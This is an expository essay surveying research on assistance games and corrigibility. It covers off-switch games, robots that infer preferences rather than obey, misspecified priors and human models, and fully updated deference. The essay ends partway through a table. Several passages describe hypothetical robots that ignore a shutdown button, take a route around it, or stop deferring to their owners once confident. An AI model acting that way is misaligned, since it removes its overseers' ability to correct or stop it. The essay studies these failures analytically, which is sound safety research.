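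The robot has the right formula in 90 per cent of cases. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot scores the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This gives either 2 or 54, both higher than the safe action's 1, so the robot treats any order to take the safe action as a mistake and takes the risky action whatever the human says.

The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases. Each has a payoff of −50, so together they contribute −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The maximum payoff is 2, so the other 95 per cent of cases contribute at most 1.9. The expected value is therefore at most −0.6, and the human would do better not to use the robot, however well she gives orders.

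Uncertainty about θ helps a little. A robot that couldn't learn θ would use its average. The risky action would then score −24 under the correct formula, so the robot would play safe, but 28 under the formula with the sign error, so the robot would take the risk. The game would therefore be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−24) = −1.5. If the human's orders are always right, the robot that learns earns 2 instead of 1 when its formula is correct and θ is 0, which raises the game's value to −1.05. Learning doesn't help when the formula has the sign error, because the robot makes the same choice for both values of θ it considers.

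Carey then adds a shutdown button, which the human can use after the robot starts the risky action but before it causes harm. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from continuing, so it ignores the button and the −2.5 remains. If a programmer instead hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, so her expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

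The hard-coded rule fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button. The robot knows that the human sometimes makes mistakes and might order a shutdown, so it takes the other route. Carey tries to remove this motive by changing what the robot receives for shutting down:

| Design of the hard-coded robot | What the robot with the sign error does | Can the human come out ahead? |
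|---|---|---|
| No route around the button | Shuts down when told | Yes, with an expected value of 0.9 |
| A free route around the button | Takes the route | No |
| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does the sound robot | No, the value is 0 |
| Shutting down earns what continuing would have earned, and the route has a small cost | Shuts down when told | Yes |
| The same reward, but the route brings a small gain | Takes the route | No |

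The last two rows use a naive version of a proposal called utility indifference. Whether it works depends on whether the robot gains or loses slightly by avoiding the button. Carey points out that it might well gain, for instance by reusing its parts. Making the robot exactly indifferent at all times doesn't solve this, because its choice is then undefined. If the robot broke every tie by deferring to the human, it would do as she said whenever it could shut down, and she would get little benefit from its judgment.

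Carey made up the 10 and 50 per cent figures, and his examples show that such failures are possible, not how likely they are. They also show where the earlier guarantees stop applying. The off-switch theorems assume that the robot's beliefs about the action are sound, but people want a shutdown button for when something in the robot is wrong. To be corrigible through uncertainty alone, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey considers this intractable and expects designers to rely on approximations that could contain errors. He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. He leaves open how to give the robot a reason to keep it.

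### When overruling the human helps her

A robot that never overruled its owner would avoid Carey's disaster, but it would also carry out all its owner's mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such a robot with one that treats orders as evidence of what the human wants. In each round the human orders an action. The obedient robot takes it, while the other takes whichever action looks best given all her orders so far.

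Suppose the owner either wants to keep all her boxes of letters or wants none of them, and the robot considers these equally likely. She says to keep five boxes and then says to throw out the sixth. The obedient robot throws it out. The other robot calculates odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, that she wants the letters and made a mistake this time, so it keeps the box. It does better than the obedient robot because it can use many of her orders instead of only the latest.

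Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's prior and human model are right, a robot that infers the human's preferences never expects to do worse than an obedient one in any round. They call the inferring robot's extra reward the autonomy advantage. In the long run, the worse the human's orders, the larger the advantage, though the robot also takes longer to learn from poor orders. The inferring robot always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, it became less and less obedient, until it followed the human only when she was right.

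*Should Robots Be Obedient?* warns that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret", because the robot's model will almost certainly be wrong in some way. A robot that acts on the preferences it infers will never follow an order that none of its candidate preferences would rank best. Suppose the owner wants half her boxes thrown out, enough to clear some space without losing every memento, but all the robot's candidates give every box the same fixed value. Each candidate then recommends throwing out all the boxes or none, so the robot won't throw out half of them, however often she asks.

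To test a wrong list more broadly, Milli and colleagues varied what the robot knew about the things people care about, which they call features. The simulated human cared about 10 features. Milli and colleagues gave the robot between 1 and 20:

- With features missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have. It could do worse than an obedient robot.
- With surplus features, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct list. It still beat the obedient robot and eventually reached the full autonomy advantage, because it could learn that the extra features didn't matter.

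When an order depends on a feature missing from the robot's model, the robot treats it as noise and discounts it. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err toward including too many features. The advice is sound, but it only covers features that somebody has thought of. In the case of the owner's letters, the designer left out sentimental value because they hadn't thought of it.

For at least one kind of robot, a wrong estimate of how reliable the human is does less damage than a missing feature. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores the prior and picks the reward function under which the human's orders would have been most probable. In Milli and colleagues' model, a wrong reliability level multiplies this robot's whole estimate by a positive constant, so the best action stays the same. For a robot that follows Bayes' rule, a wrong reliability level can change the action, because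 it affects how much weight the orders get relative to the prior. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.05 that the owner wants the box, a single "no" raises this to 0.32 if it believes she errs one time in ten, and to 0.84 if it believes one time in a hundred. It throws out the box in the first case and keeps it in the second.

The maximum-likelihood robot has another useful property. When it has seen only one order, it follows that order as long as some candidate would rank the ordered action best. Milli and colleagues turn this into a test for missing features:

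1. For a fixed number of rounds, 10 in their simulation, the robot simply obeys.
2. For each of those rounds it also works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence.
3. If its choices match the orders nearly every time, it starts acting on its inferences.
4. If they match less often, its list of features is probably wrong, and it goes on obeying for good.

The simulated robot that used this test did better than the one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The general method is called policy mixing, because the robot mixes an obedient policy with an inferring one. It gives the robot a way to notice that every candidate fits badly, which Bayes' rule alone does not. Statisticians do the same when they check a fitted model's predictions against the data, and *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* recommends this check for clinical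 trials. The hoarder's robot would have failed such a check, since it expected 34 refusals in every hundred answers and heard 50.

Carey objects that the test is reliable only if the rest of the robot's model is accurate. Suppose the household robot has one internal label, "clear the box away", for both carrying a box to the attic and putting it in the bin. During the trial period the owner asks for the attic ten times. The robot records ten orders to clear the box away, finds that it would have chosen the same each time, and passes the test. It then puts every box in the bin. If shutting down shared a label with another action, the robot could pass the test and then ignore every shutdown order.

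The objection is correct, but it applies to faults in how the robot perceives orders. The test catches an incomplete list of preferences when the gap shows up in what people ask for, and the robot then falls back on obedience. The test misses a gap that stays hidden during the trial, either because the orders are mislabelled or because nothing in those ten rounds involved the missing feature.

### Is a utility function the right kind of hypothesis?

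All the candidates so far have been reward functions. If a person's values do not take that form, adding more reward functions to the prior will not capture them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that reward and utility functions are at best approximations of what people prefer.

One reason is that people sometimes cannot rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equal. They also cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

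A utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences, in which a person neither prefers one option to another nor values them equally. Suppose the owner cannot say whether she would rather keep the letters or use the space for a desk. If she valued the two equally, adding a free lamp to the desk would decide the matter, but she finds that she still cannot choose. No utility function fits this, because the desk with the lamp must score higher than the desk alone, and the desk alone must score the same as the letters. A robot whose prior contains only utility functions will settle on whichever one best predicts her hesitant answers, probably one that scores the two options almost equally. It will then treat a lamp as reason enough to throw out the letters.

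Preferences also change. In an assistance game θ stays fixed, so the robot treats evidence from any time as evidence about the same thing. Suppose the owner told the robot twenty times that she did not care about the letters, and then her father died. Under the 10 per cent error rate, she would have to say twenty times that she wants them just to bring the robot back to even odds. A designer could let θ change by some rule, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss partial remedies, such as aiming at what a person would want if she were better informed. They see no obvious way to handle changes that are neither improvements in knowledge nor mistakes, especially when the machine itself may have caused them.

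Their deeper objection is that preferences are not basic. People work out what they prefer from reasons, using concepts such as honesty, beauty or health, and a ranking alone leaves those reasons out. A robot that knew why the owner kept the letters could guess that she would also want the photographs. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this objection and criticises AI researchers for largely adopting, without considering alternatives, the assumption that behaviour reveals values.

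This doesn't rule out assistance games everywhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people can usually say how much quality is worth in money, so a reward function is fairly safe for the booking program. For an assistant that helps a person with her whole life, they recommend replacing her preferences with a standard that suits the assistant's role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Somebody would still have to write and interpret that standard, so getting the inputs right would remain difficult, but people outside the machine could argue about the standard and revise it.

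A designer could also keep the Bayesian method and widen the list of candidate utility functions, for example with functions that score each value separately and leave some options unranked. But wider lists are harder to learn from. If a person buys ten apples and then two oranges, a reasonable utility function might rate apples above oranges. Another function gives a score of 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else, and it explains the data perfectly. A wider list contains more functions like the second, and only the prior can keep the robot from favoring them.

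### How weak can a prior be?

To address the worry that the prior might exclude the true preferences, Russell proposes starting with a weak prior, one that spreads its probability widely, and letting it converge gradually. In an exchange published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander illustrated the critics' case with an AI that believes people want the universe covered in paperclips and is unsure only of the colour. Russell replied that this AI is completely certain of a terrible objective, which could happen only if somebody chose a prior that gave zero probability to everything except paperclips in one of three colours.

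He is right that this is where the disaster comes from, but a designer can cause one without such a foolish choice. In Carey's example, the prior over θ is correct, but a single wrong sign makes the θ = 1 candidate score the risky action at 54 instead of −50. In the household example, the list may cover thousands of preferences about noise and tidiness but leave out one. Berk's result also implies that a robot whose prior excludes the truth can start out very uncertain and still become nearly certain of a wrong candidate.

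The prior would have to cover every possibility that matters, including those nobody has thought of. A universal prior does this for everything a program can express, but only with unlimited computation. A designer might instead reserve some probability for "none of the above". But to use that entry, the robot needs to know how an owner with unlisted wishes would behave and what each action would be worth to her, and nobody can specify this for wishes nobody has described. The test by Milli and colleagues avoids this problem by having the robot obey when its candidate preferences predict the owner's behavior badly.

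In his second reply, Russell grants that the prior might exclude the true utility function U*. He supposes that it includes another, U′, that is 0.1 per cent off, meaning that a machine maximising U′ would give people at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they would get from one maximising U*. He thinks this would probably be far better than what people could achieve on their own.

The claim is hard to dispute in that form, because Russell measures the error by how well people end up. But the evidence favours candidates that predict what people do, and a candidate with a small error in prediction can still cause a large loss. Suppose the owner has 1,000 boxes. Throwing out 999 of them is worth 10 each to her, but the last contains the only copy of her will, which is worth 10,000 to her. A candidate that treats every box as clutter is right about 99.9 per cent of them. A robot that follows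 it gains her 9,990 and loses her 10,000, leaving her 10 worse off than if it had done nothing. Asking her about each box would hardly help, because the robot expects about 100 mistaken refusals in 1,000 answers, and her "no" to the last box would look like one of them.

Yudkowsky's answer is much more pessimistic than this example. He holds that under any learning rule people know how to state, the agent will decide that more evidence is not worth gathering while its average utility function is still far from true human values, and that maximising this average would destroy everything people value. He does not prove this, and Russell does not prove that a practical prior would include a U′ as close as 0.1 per cent. Milli and colleagues' simulations fall between the two positions. Robots whose models were missing features sometimes did worse than obedient ones, but the rounds were independent,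 so a mistake could not do lasting damage.

Alexander and Russell were also partly answering different questions. Alexander had written that an AI whose final objective differs from people's by 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent has the same reason to resist shutdown as one whose objective is to make paperclips. Russell's figure concerns how much people would lose if they could not switch such an AI off, which might be very little at 0.1 per cent. Alexander thought the disagreement came down to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. It could, because omitting one feature is enough to produce such a model. The harm would depend on how much people care about the omitted feature.

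## What happens when the human model is wrong?

Even if a designer listed every preference a person might have, the robot would still need a human model to connect those preferences with the person's actions. If the model gets the probabilities of the actions wrong, the robot can reject the person's true preferences even though they were on the list.

### How an action becomes evidence

Most researchers use the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model after a formula of the same shape in physics. It extends the rule that the erratic human followed in the off-switch game to any number of options. If a person picks one action a from a set, then

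$$P(a\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\lambda R(a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda R(a';\theta)}}$$

The number λ, which equals 1/β in the off-switch game, sets how close to optimal the human's choices are in the model. If a choice affects what she can do later, the formula uses the total reward she could expect after each action instead of the immediate reward.

Consider an office worker who prefers tea. The coffee machine stands next to her desk, and from habit she takes coffee 14 times in 20. An assistant that orders her drinks has two candidates on its list, "prefers tea" and "prefers coffee", and starts with even odds. It assumes that she takes the drink she prefers 90 per cent of the time. The odds for coffee become

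$$\frac{0.9^{14}\times 0.1^{6}}{0.1^{14}\times 0.9^{6}}=9^{8}=43{,}046{,}721$$

The assistant now puts the odds at about 43 million to one in favour of the wrong drink, although it began by giving the right one a probability of a half. More evidence makes this worse. If she takes coffee 70 times in 100, the odds are 9⁴⁰, or about 10³⁸, to one. If she starts asking for tea after the first 20 cups, and the assistant assumes the same 10 per cent error rate for requests, she has to ask eight times to bring the odds back to even.

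A learner that assumes noisy rationality treats each departure from a person's preference as a separate mistake. But a habit causes the same mistake repeatedly, which misleads the learner about what the person prefers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues on this failure.

A designer who knew about the habit could have told the assistant that in this office, people who prefer tea take coffee 70 per cent of the time and people who prefer coffee take it 90 per cent of the time. The same 20 cups would then favour tea by about 22 to 1.

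Suppose instead that the designer doesn't know how often the woman takes the drink she prefers, and lets the assistant infer it. If the assistant considers only rates above one half, it concludes that she prefers coffee and takes it 70 per cent of the time. If it considers lower rates too, it finds a second explanation, that she prefers tea and takes it only 30 per cent of the time. Both explanations predict that she takes coffee 70 per cent of the time, so observing more of her choices won't show which is right.

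### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this tie is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all her biases. They assume that the machine already knows what she would do in every situation. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had called a similar task the "easy" goal inference problem because the machine has this knowledge and unlimited computing power, but he argued that even this version was hard.

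For the office worker, all of these pairs fit everything she does:

| What she wants | How she turns it into action | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tea (the truth) | Habit often overrides her preference | Bring tea |
| Nothing | She does what she does, whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| Exactly what she does, at the moment she does it | She always picks what she wants most | Keep everything as it is |
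| To avoid exactly what she does | She always picks what she wants least | Stop her doing it |
| The reverse of everything she really wants | She plans as in the first row, but for the opposite of what she wants | Bring whatever she likes least |

Every reward function can be paired with a planner that fits a person's behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward function and just produce that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible loss.

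Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as a universal prior does, by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three strange pairs in the middle of the table add only a few instructions to such a description, so they are about as short as possible. The true pair also has to state how strong each bias is, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and how far for wine. If this took 1,000 extra bits, a universal prior would make each strange pair about 10³⁰¹ times as probable as the true one. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out in discussing the paper, data cannot undo this,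 because the pairs all make the same predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange pairs are close to the shortest ones in any programming language that can briefly express operations such as a change of sign. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is much longer. Their evidence is that people disagree with one another, and with their own earlier judgments, about what counts as irrational. The last row of the table doesn't depend on this conjecture, because its pair is the true pair with two signs changed and is therefore about as simple.

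The reversed pair also removes the robot's reason to ask. Suppose the household robot gives equal probability to an owner who wants to keep the box and answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, and to one who wants it gone and answers wrongly 90 per cent of the time. Both would say no nine times in ten, so a "no" leaves the robot's doubt at 0.5. If the robot waits for an answer, the box goes out one time in ten, which is worth −10 with the first owner and +10 with the second, so waiting is worth 0 on average. Acting at once is also worth 0. The argument that an uncertain robot gains by deferring therefore depends on the assumption that people's answers track what they want, which the robot cannot establish however long it watches them.

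Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as wanting something or making a mistake. They are fairly hopeful that these assumptions can be found. People judge one another's preferences and lapses all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions, and a machine given a few of these might learn the rest from data. But even a mild assumption can mislead the machine. If it assumes that people choose what they prefer more often than not, it can rule out the reversed owner, but it also concludes that the office worker prefers coffee.

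### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an inaccurate human model is good enough. They consider a learner with unlimited data that picks a reward function which would produce the observed behaviour if its human model were right. The model tolerates an error if the learned reward function is always equivalent to the true one.

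If "equivalent" means having the same best policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates an error exactly when the person's most frequent choice in every situation is also her best one. Her mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The office worker doesn't meet this condition, because she takes coffee most often even though it isn't her best choice.

A stricter meaning is that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine must choose among second-best plans. In this sense, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of λ. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in either sense.

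In the 2023 analysis, none of the standard models tolerated a mistake about how steeply people discount later rewards or how actions change the world. That analysis required an exact match, though, and Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward function. In 2024 they measured the size of the errors and found that it might not. On their scale from 0 to 1, 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike, and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. If the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions differ at all from the real ones, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions.

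The reason is that some changes to a reward function leave no trace in behaviour. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ like this:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The reward function R′ adds a bonus Φ to R when the person enters a state and subtracts it when she leaves. Over time the bonuses cancel, apart from a constant that depends on where she started, so R and R′ rank policies identically and the standard models predict the same behaviour for both. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 therefore cannot distinguish R from R′ and might settle on either. If her real factor is 0.98, the bonuses no longer cancel, and 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left over each time she enters a state s′. Φ can be arbitrarily large. If it is 1,000 for the office lobby and the learner has settled on R′, the learned reward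 function gives her an extra 10 for every visit to the lobby, which could easily outweigh her real preferences.

This shows that the guarantee fails, but not that learners usually go wrong in this way. A prior that favours modest reward functions would make a bonus of 1,000 unlikely. Skalse and Abate agree that a shorter list of candidates might avoid the problem, but add that the list must still contain the true reward function. A designer who used this remedy would rely on the prior to make up for errors in the human model.

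Another of Skalse and Abate's 2024 results concerns human models that predict behaviour almost perfectly. For a wide class of models that includes the Boltzmann model, very different reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour. For example, one office worker might very slightly prefer tea and take it 50.1 per cent of the time, while another very slightly prefers coffee and takes tea 49.9 per cent of the time. A small error in observing either could lead a learner to confuse the two, even though their reward functions are a distance of 1 apart, the maximum. This distance measure ignores how strong a preference is, though, and neither worker would much mind getting the wrong drink. Skalse and Abate allow that a less strict measure might permit weaker guarantees.

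### Do better human models lead to better rewards?

No human model will be perfect, so designers need to know how much of the error they have to remove, a question raised in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If small errors could ruin the inferred reward, work on better models might be wasted. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) presents a pessimistic result and a more hopeful one.

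The pessimistic theorem covers tasks in which actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any human model and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person who fits the model almost exactly but whose demonstrations lead the learner to infer preferences far from her own. She behaves as the model predicts, except that if she has certain preferences, she is strongly biased toward the exact actions in the data. Those actions can be such a small share of the possible ones that her overall behaviour barely differs from the model's predictions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the recorded actions exactly.

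The hopeful theorem limits the expected error in the inferred reward parameter:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times D(\text{real behaviour}\,\|\,\text{human model})$$

Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the situations the person meets, and c measures how sharply the probability of an action depends on θ. The theorem requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an option less attractive, raising it further must not make the option more attractive again.

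In the office worker's case, the size of the error depends on the strength of her habit. Suppose that λ is 1, that tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee, and that the habit affects her choices as if coffee were worth an extra 1.85. She then takes coffee 70 per cent of the time. An assistant that can estimate the strength of her preference but knows nothing about the habit concludes that coffee is worth 0.85 more to her than tea, an error of 1.85, equal to the strength of the habit. If the habit were only 0.5, the assistant would conclude that tea is worth 0.5 more, which underrates her preference but still leads it to bring the right drink. It gets the drink wrong only when the habit is stronger than the preference.

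Hong and colleagues then tested how errors in the human model related to errors in the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds, simulated demonstrators could stop at a nearby point worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal with a higher reward. The learner had to infer that higher reward. Three moves in ten went in an unintended direction. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others cared too much about near rewards. In the spacecraft-landing game *Lunar Lander*, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. For this game, the researchers also used recordings of 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. In both settings, the inferred reward improved as the model came closer to the demonstrator's real behaviour. With the human data, they found no sign that a small error in the model led to a terrible inferred reward.

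Skalse and Abate are not persuaded that this carries over to human preferences. They object that the hopeful theorem assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and that nobody has shown how often the log-concavity condition holds. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions, since two functions can be very close and still rank everything in opposite orders, as with the two office workers who hardly care. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they set the first problem aside, and they give a simple navigation example that breaks the log-concavity condition. They warn that anyone who relied on the theorem where that condition fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

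The two sets of results are compatible because the learners had different amounts to learn. In *Lunar Lander*, the only unknown was one number, the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate mostly let the learner consider every possible reward function. A smaller set of candidates makes a wrong human model less harmful, but it is also more likely to leave out what the person wants.

*Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, measures the harm from using the Boltzmann model for everyone. It compares a learner that knew which kind of bias a simulated person had with one that always assumed noisy rationality. In randomly generated decision problems and a car simulation, the harm from using the wrong model was much greater than the differences between biases. In one example, the person looks at most four steps ahead, so she sees a nearby reward but not a larger one farther off. A learner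 that assumes she saw both infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. Hong and colleagues cite the same study as finding that a known bias can make a person easier to learn from than a perfect demonstrator.

### Options the person never considered

A human model must also specify what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices the cheaper, bigger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

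They studied such errors with simulated people in four grid worlds that contained lava. Reaching the goal was worth 2, and the robot had to infer how much the person minded lava and how much she minded each extra step. In each test the person demonstrated the best route among those open to her, while the robot assumed a different set of routes. Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors into five kinds and ran 24 tests of each. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options:

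| Routes the robot assumed, compared with her real ones | Could she have taken the best route of all? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most of these errors didn't change what the robot did. In the first two rows, swapping the robot's list with the person's turns one kind of error into the other, and Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average. A negative regret means the wrong list happened to help by making the robot more confident of something true.

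A few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7, produce the high average in the last row. In these cases the person has only poor routes to choose from and takes the least bad one. The robot wrongly believes that she could have taken shorter routes with less lava and that hers was the worst available, so it infers that she prefers long routes through lava. Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural error, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed she had also considered routes that didn't. This error led to a regret of 0.666.

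Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to assume too many options rather than too few, which resembles the advice by Milli and colleagues to include too many features. Freedman and colleagues chose most of their lists of options at random, so the averages don't show how often people's real blind spots would produce the worst kind of error. A robot can at least detect when someone does something it had assumed was impossible, and they say it should then fall back on a safe default behaviour.

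### Is the person teaching the robot?

A robot in an assistance game may not know whether the human is simply doing the task or trying to teach the robot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that, in any game where both players receive the same reward, assuming the human is simply doing the task is more robust to being wrong than assuming she is teaching. Their experiments with human data support this.

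The literal reading has its own drawback, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes as an inference ceiling. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

If she wants the first shape, her only sensible move is to the side. If she wants the second, a literal builder is equally likely to start with the side or the top. A block at the side is therefore only twice as probable under the first shape as under the second. If b is the robot's prior for the first shape, its posterior after seeing a block at the side can be at most

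$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With a prior of 0.2, the robot's probability that she wants the first shape rises only to one third, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Placing her own block on top wouldn't help, since the robot would take this as proof that she wanted the second shape. Whenever the prior is below one third, nothing she does can get her the first shape. Assuming she is more rational doesn't raise the highest probability the robot can reach, because the formula already describes a person who never makes a mistake.

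A robot that expects to be taught reads the same moves differently. It reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would start with the top, to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Starting with the top loses her nothing. In this game the robot can become certain after one move, whatever its prior was. With the prior of 0.2, assuming that the prior matches how often people want each shape, the chances of finishing the right one are:

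| | Person just builds | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reads her literally | 80% | 80% |
| Robot expects teaching | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the second shape, so it is right for the 80 per cent of people who want that shape. The robot that expects teaching fails when someone who wants the second shape starts at the side without intending it as a signal. Expecting teaching is the better policy if more than half of people teach. The literal robot's worst result is 80 per cent, against 60 per cent for the robot that expects teaching, which agrees with Milli and Dragan.

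*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* responds by shifting the question from whether the robot's model of people is accurate to how much control people have over the result. Even if that model is wrong, a robot that expects teaching responds more to people's actions than a literal robot does. In the paper's computed example with blocks, someone who learns how this robot interprets her moves can get it to make either shape. With the literal robot, she can do nothing to get the first shape. This is a good reason to prefer the robot that expects teaching if people have time to learn its conventions. The evidence is a proof and the blocks example, and it doesn't show how real people would behave with such a robot.

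### Can speech and other evidence narrow the error?

Russell counts speech as behaviour, so an assistant that follows his principles could learn from what people say as well as what they do. A defender can argue that each source of evidence has its own faults, and that combining many sources will reveal them. Skalse and Abate suggest combining observed behaviour with other kinds of data. The hopeful theorem of Hong and colleagues also supports this approach, as long as the extra evidence improves the human model.

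The value of one sentence from the office worker depends on what the assistant's human model allows for. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that she is an ordinary coffee drinker, who takes coffee 90 per cent of the time. It sees her take coffee 14 times in 20, and then she says she would rather have tea. It assumes that such a statement is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| Who else the assistant allows for | Probability that she prefers tea, after 20 cups | After she says so |
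|---|---|---|
| Only ordinary tea drinkers, who take tea 90% of the time | About 1 in 43 million | About 1 in 5 million |
| Also, with probability 0.05, tea drinkers whose habit makes them take coffee 70% of the time | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Also, with probability 0.05, coffee drinkers who take tea 30% of the time | 0.41 | 0.86 |

Without the habit on its list, the assistant hardly reacts to what she says. Giving the habit a probability of 0.05 is enough to change its conclusion. In the last row, the cups fit a tea drinker with a habit about as well as a coffee drinker who likes some variety, so the conclusion depends mostly on her statement.

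The assistant still has to interpret her statement. Freedman and colleagues build on a framework by Jeon, Milli and Dragan that treats a sentence, a correction or a comparison as a Boltzmann choice from a set of options. The assistant can be wrong about this set too. If she says that coffee is fine because she believes the tea has run out, an assistant that thinks she could have asked for tea makes the same mistake as the robot with the peanuts. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to speech, because a person's complete behaviour includes everything she would say.

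People are also unreliable about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's answers about their own values, and research showing that people are partly blind to their own biases. Different sources correct one another only to the extent that their errors have different causes. If habit also makes the office worker say "coffee, please" at the counter 7 times in 10, ten orders multiply the odds for coffee by another 9⁴, or 6,561.

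A machine might learn people's biases instead of having a designer list them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from several similar tasks, and Hong and colleagues report that Shah's group found it difficult without prior knowledge. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for choices that make little sense under its model and ask the person what her options were.

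Asking works if the assistant treats her answers about herself as better evidence than her habits. In the table, her statement settles the matter because the assistant assumes she is right about her own tastes nine times in ten. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the assistant could not have learned it from the cups. People make the same assumption about one another, but they make exceptions, for instance when a heavy smoker says she could stop whenever she liked. A designer who relies on speech has to decide which exceptions the machine should make.

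## Does the agent keep accepting correction as it learns?

Suppose a designer has included the person's true preferences on the robot's list and given it an accurate model of her. As the robot learns what she wants, it has less doubt, and therefore less reason to let her stop it.

The household robot can lose that reason after one answer. Suppose the owner's boxes all hold the same kind of papers, so she wants to keep all of them or none. The robot starts with its usual doubt of 0.3, and her error rate is 10 per cent. It asks whether to throw out the first box, and she says yes. Its doubt falls to about 0.045, which is below her error rate. For the second box alone, acting is worth 9.1 and asking is worth 8.5, so the robot throws it out without asking.

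*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms the earlier result that a robot facing a fallible human leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her preferences. If the robot's beliefs are sound, its owner does better on average when it stops asking for her approval. But if they are unsound, it will have stopped asking when she needs it to accept correction.

### Learning first and acting later

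Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general form of this difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. His argument, in the Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference*, goes further than the example of the boxes because it concerns a machine that is still very uncertain.

Suppose a machine manages a valley for its owners. It believes they want a forest, farmland or a town there, each with probability 1/3. The best result the machine could achieve under the owners' true utility function scores 1, and a result designed for either of the other two scores 0. The machine believes the owners know which they want. If it shuts down, they will develop the valley themselves, less skilfully, and score 0.7.

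The machine leans slightly toward the forest and starts planting. The owners run for the off switch. According to the machine's human model, they wouldn't do this if they wanted a forest, so it rules the forest out and gives farmland and the town a probability of 1/2 each. Its options are now worth the following:

| Option | Before the owners react | After they run for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Plant the forest | 1/3 | 0 |
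| Make farmland | 1/3 | 1/2 |
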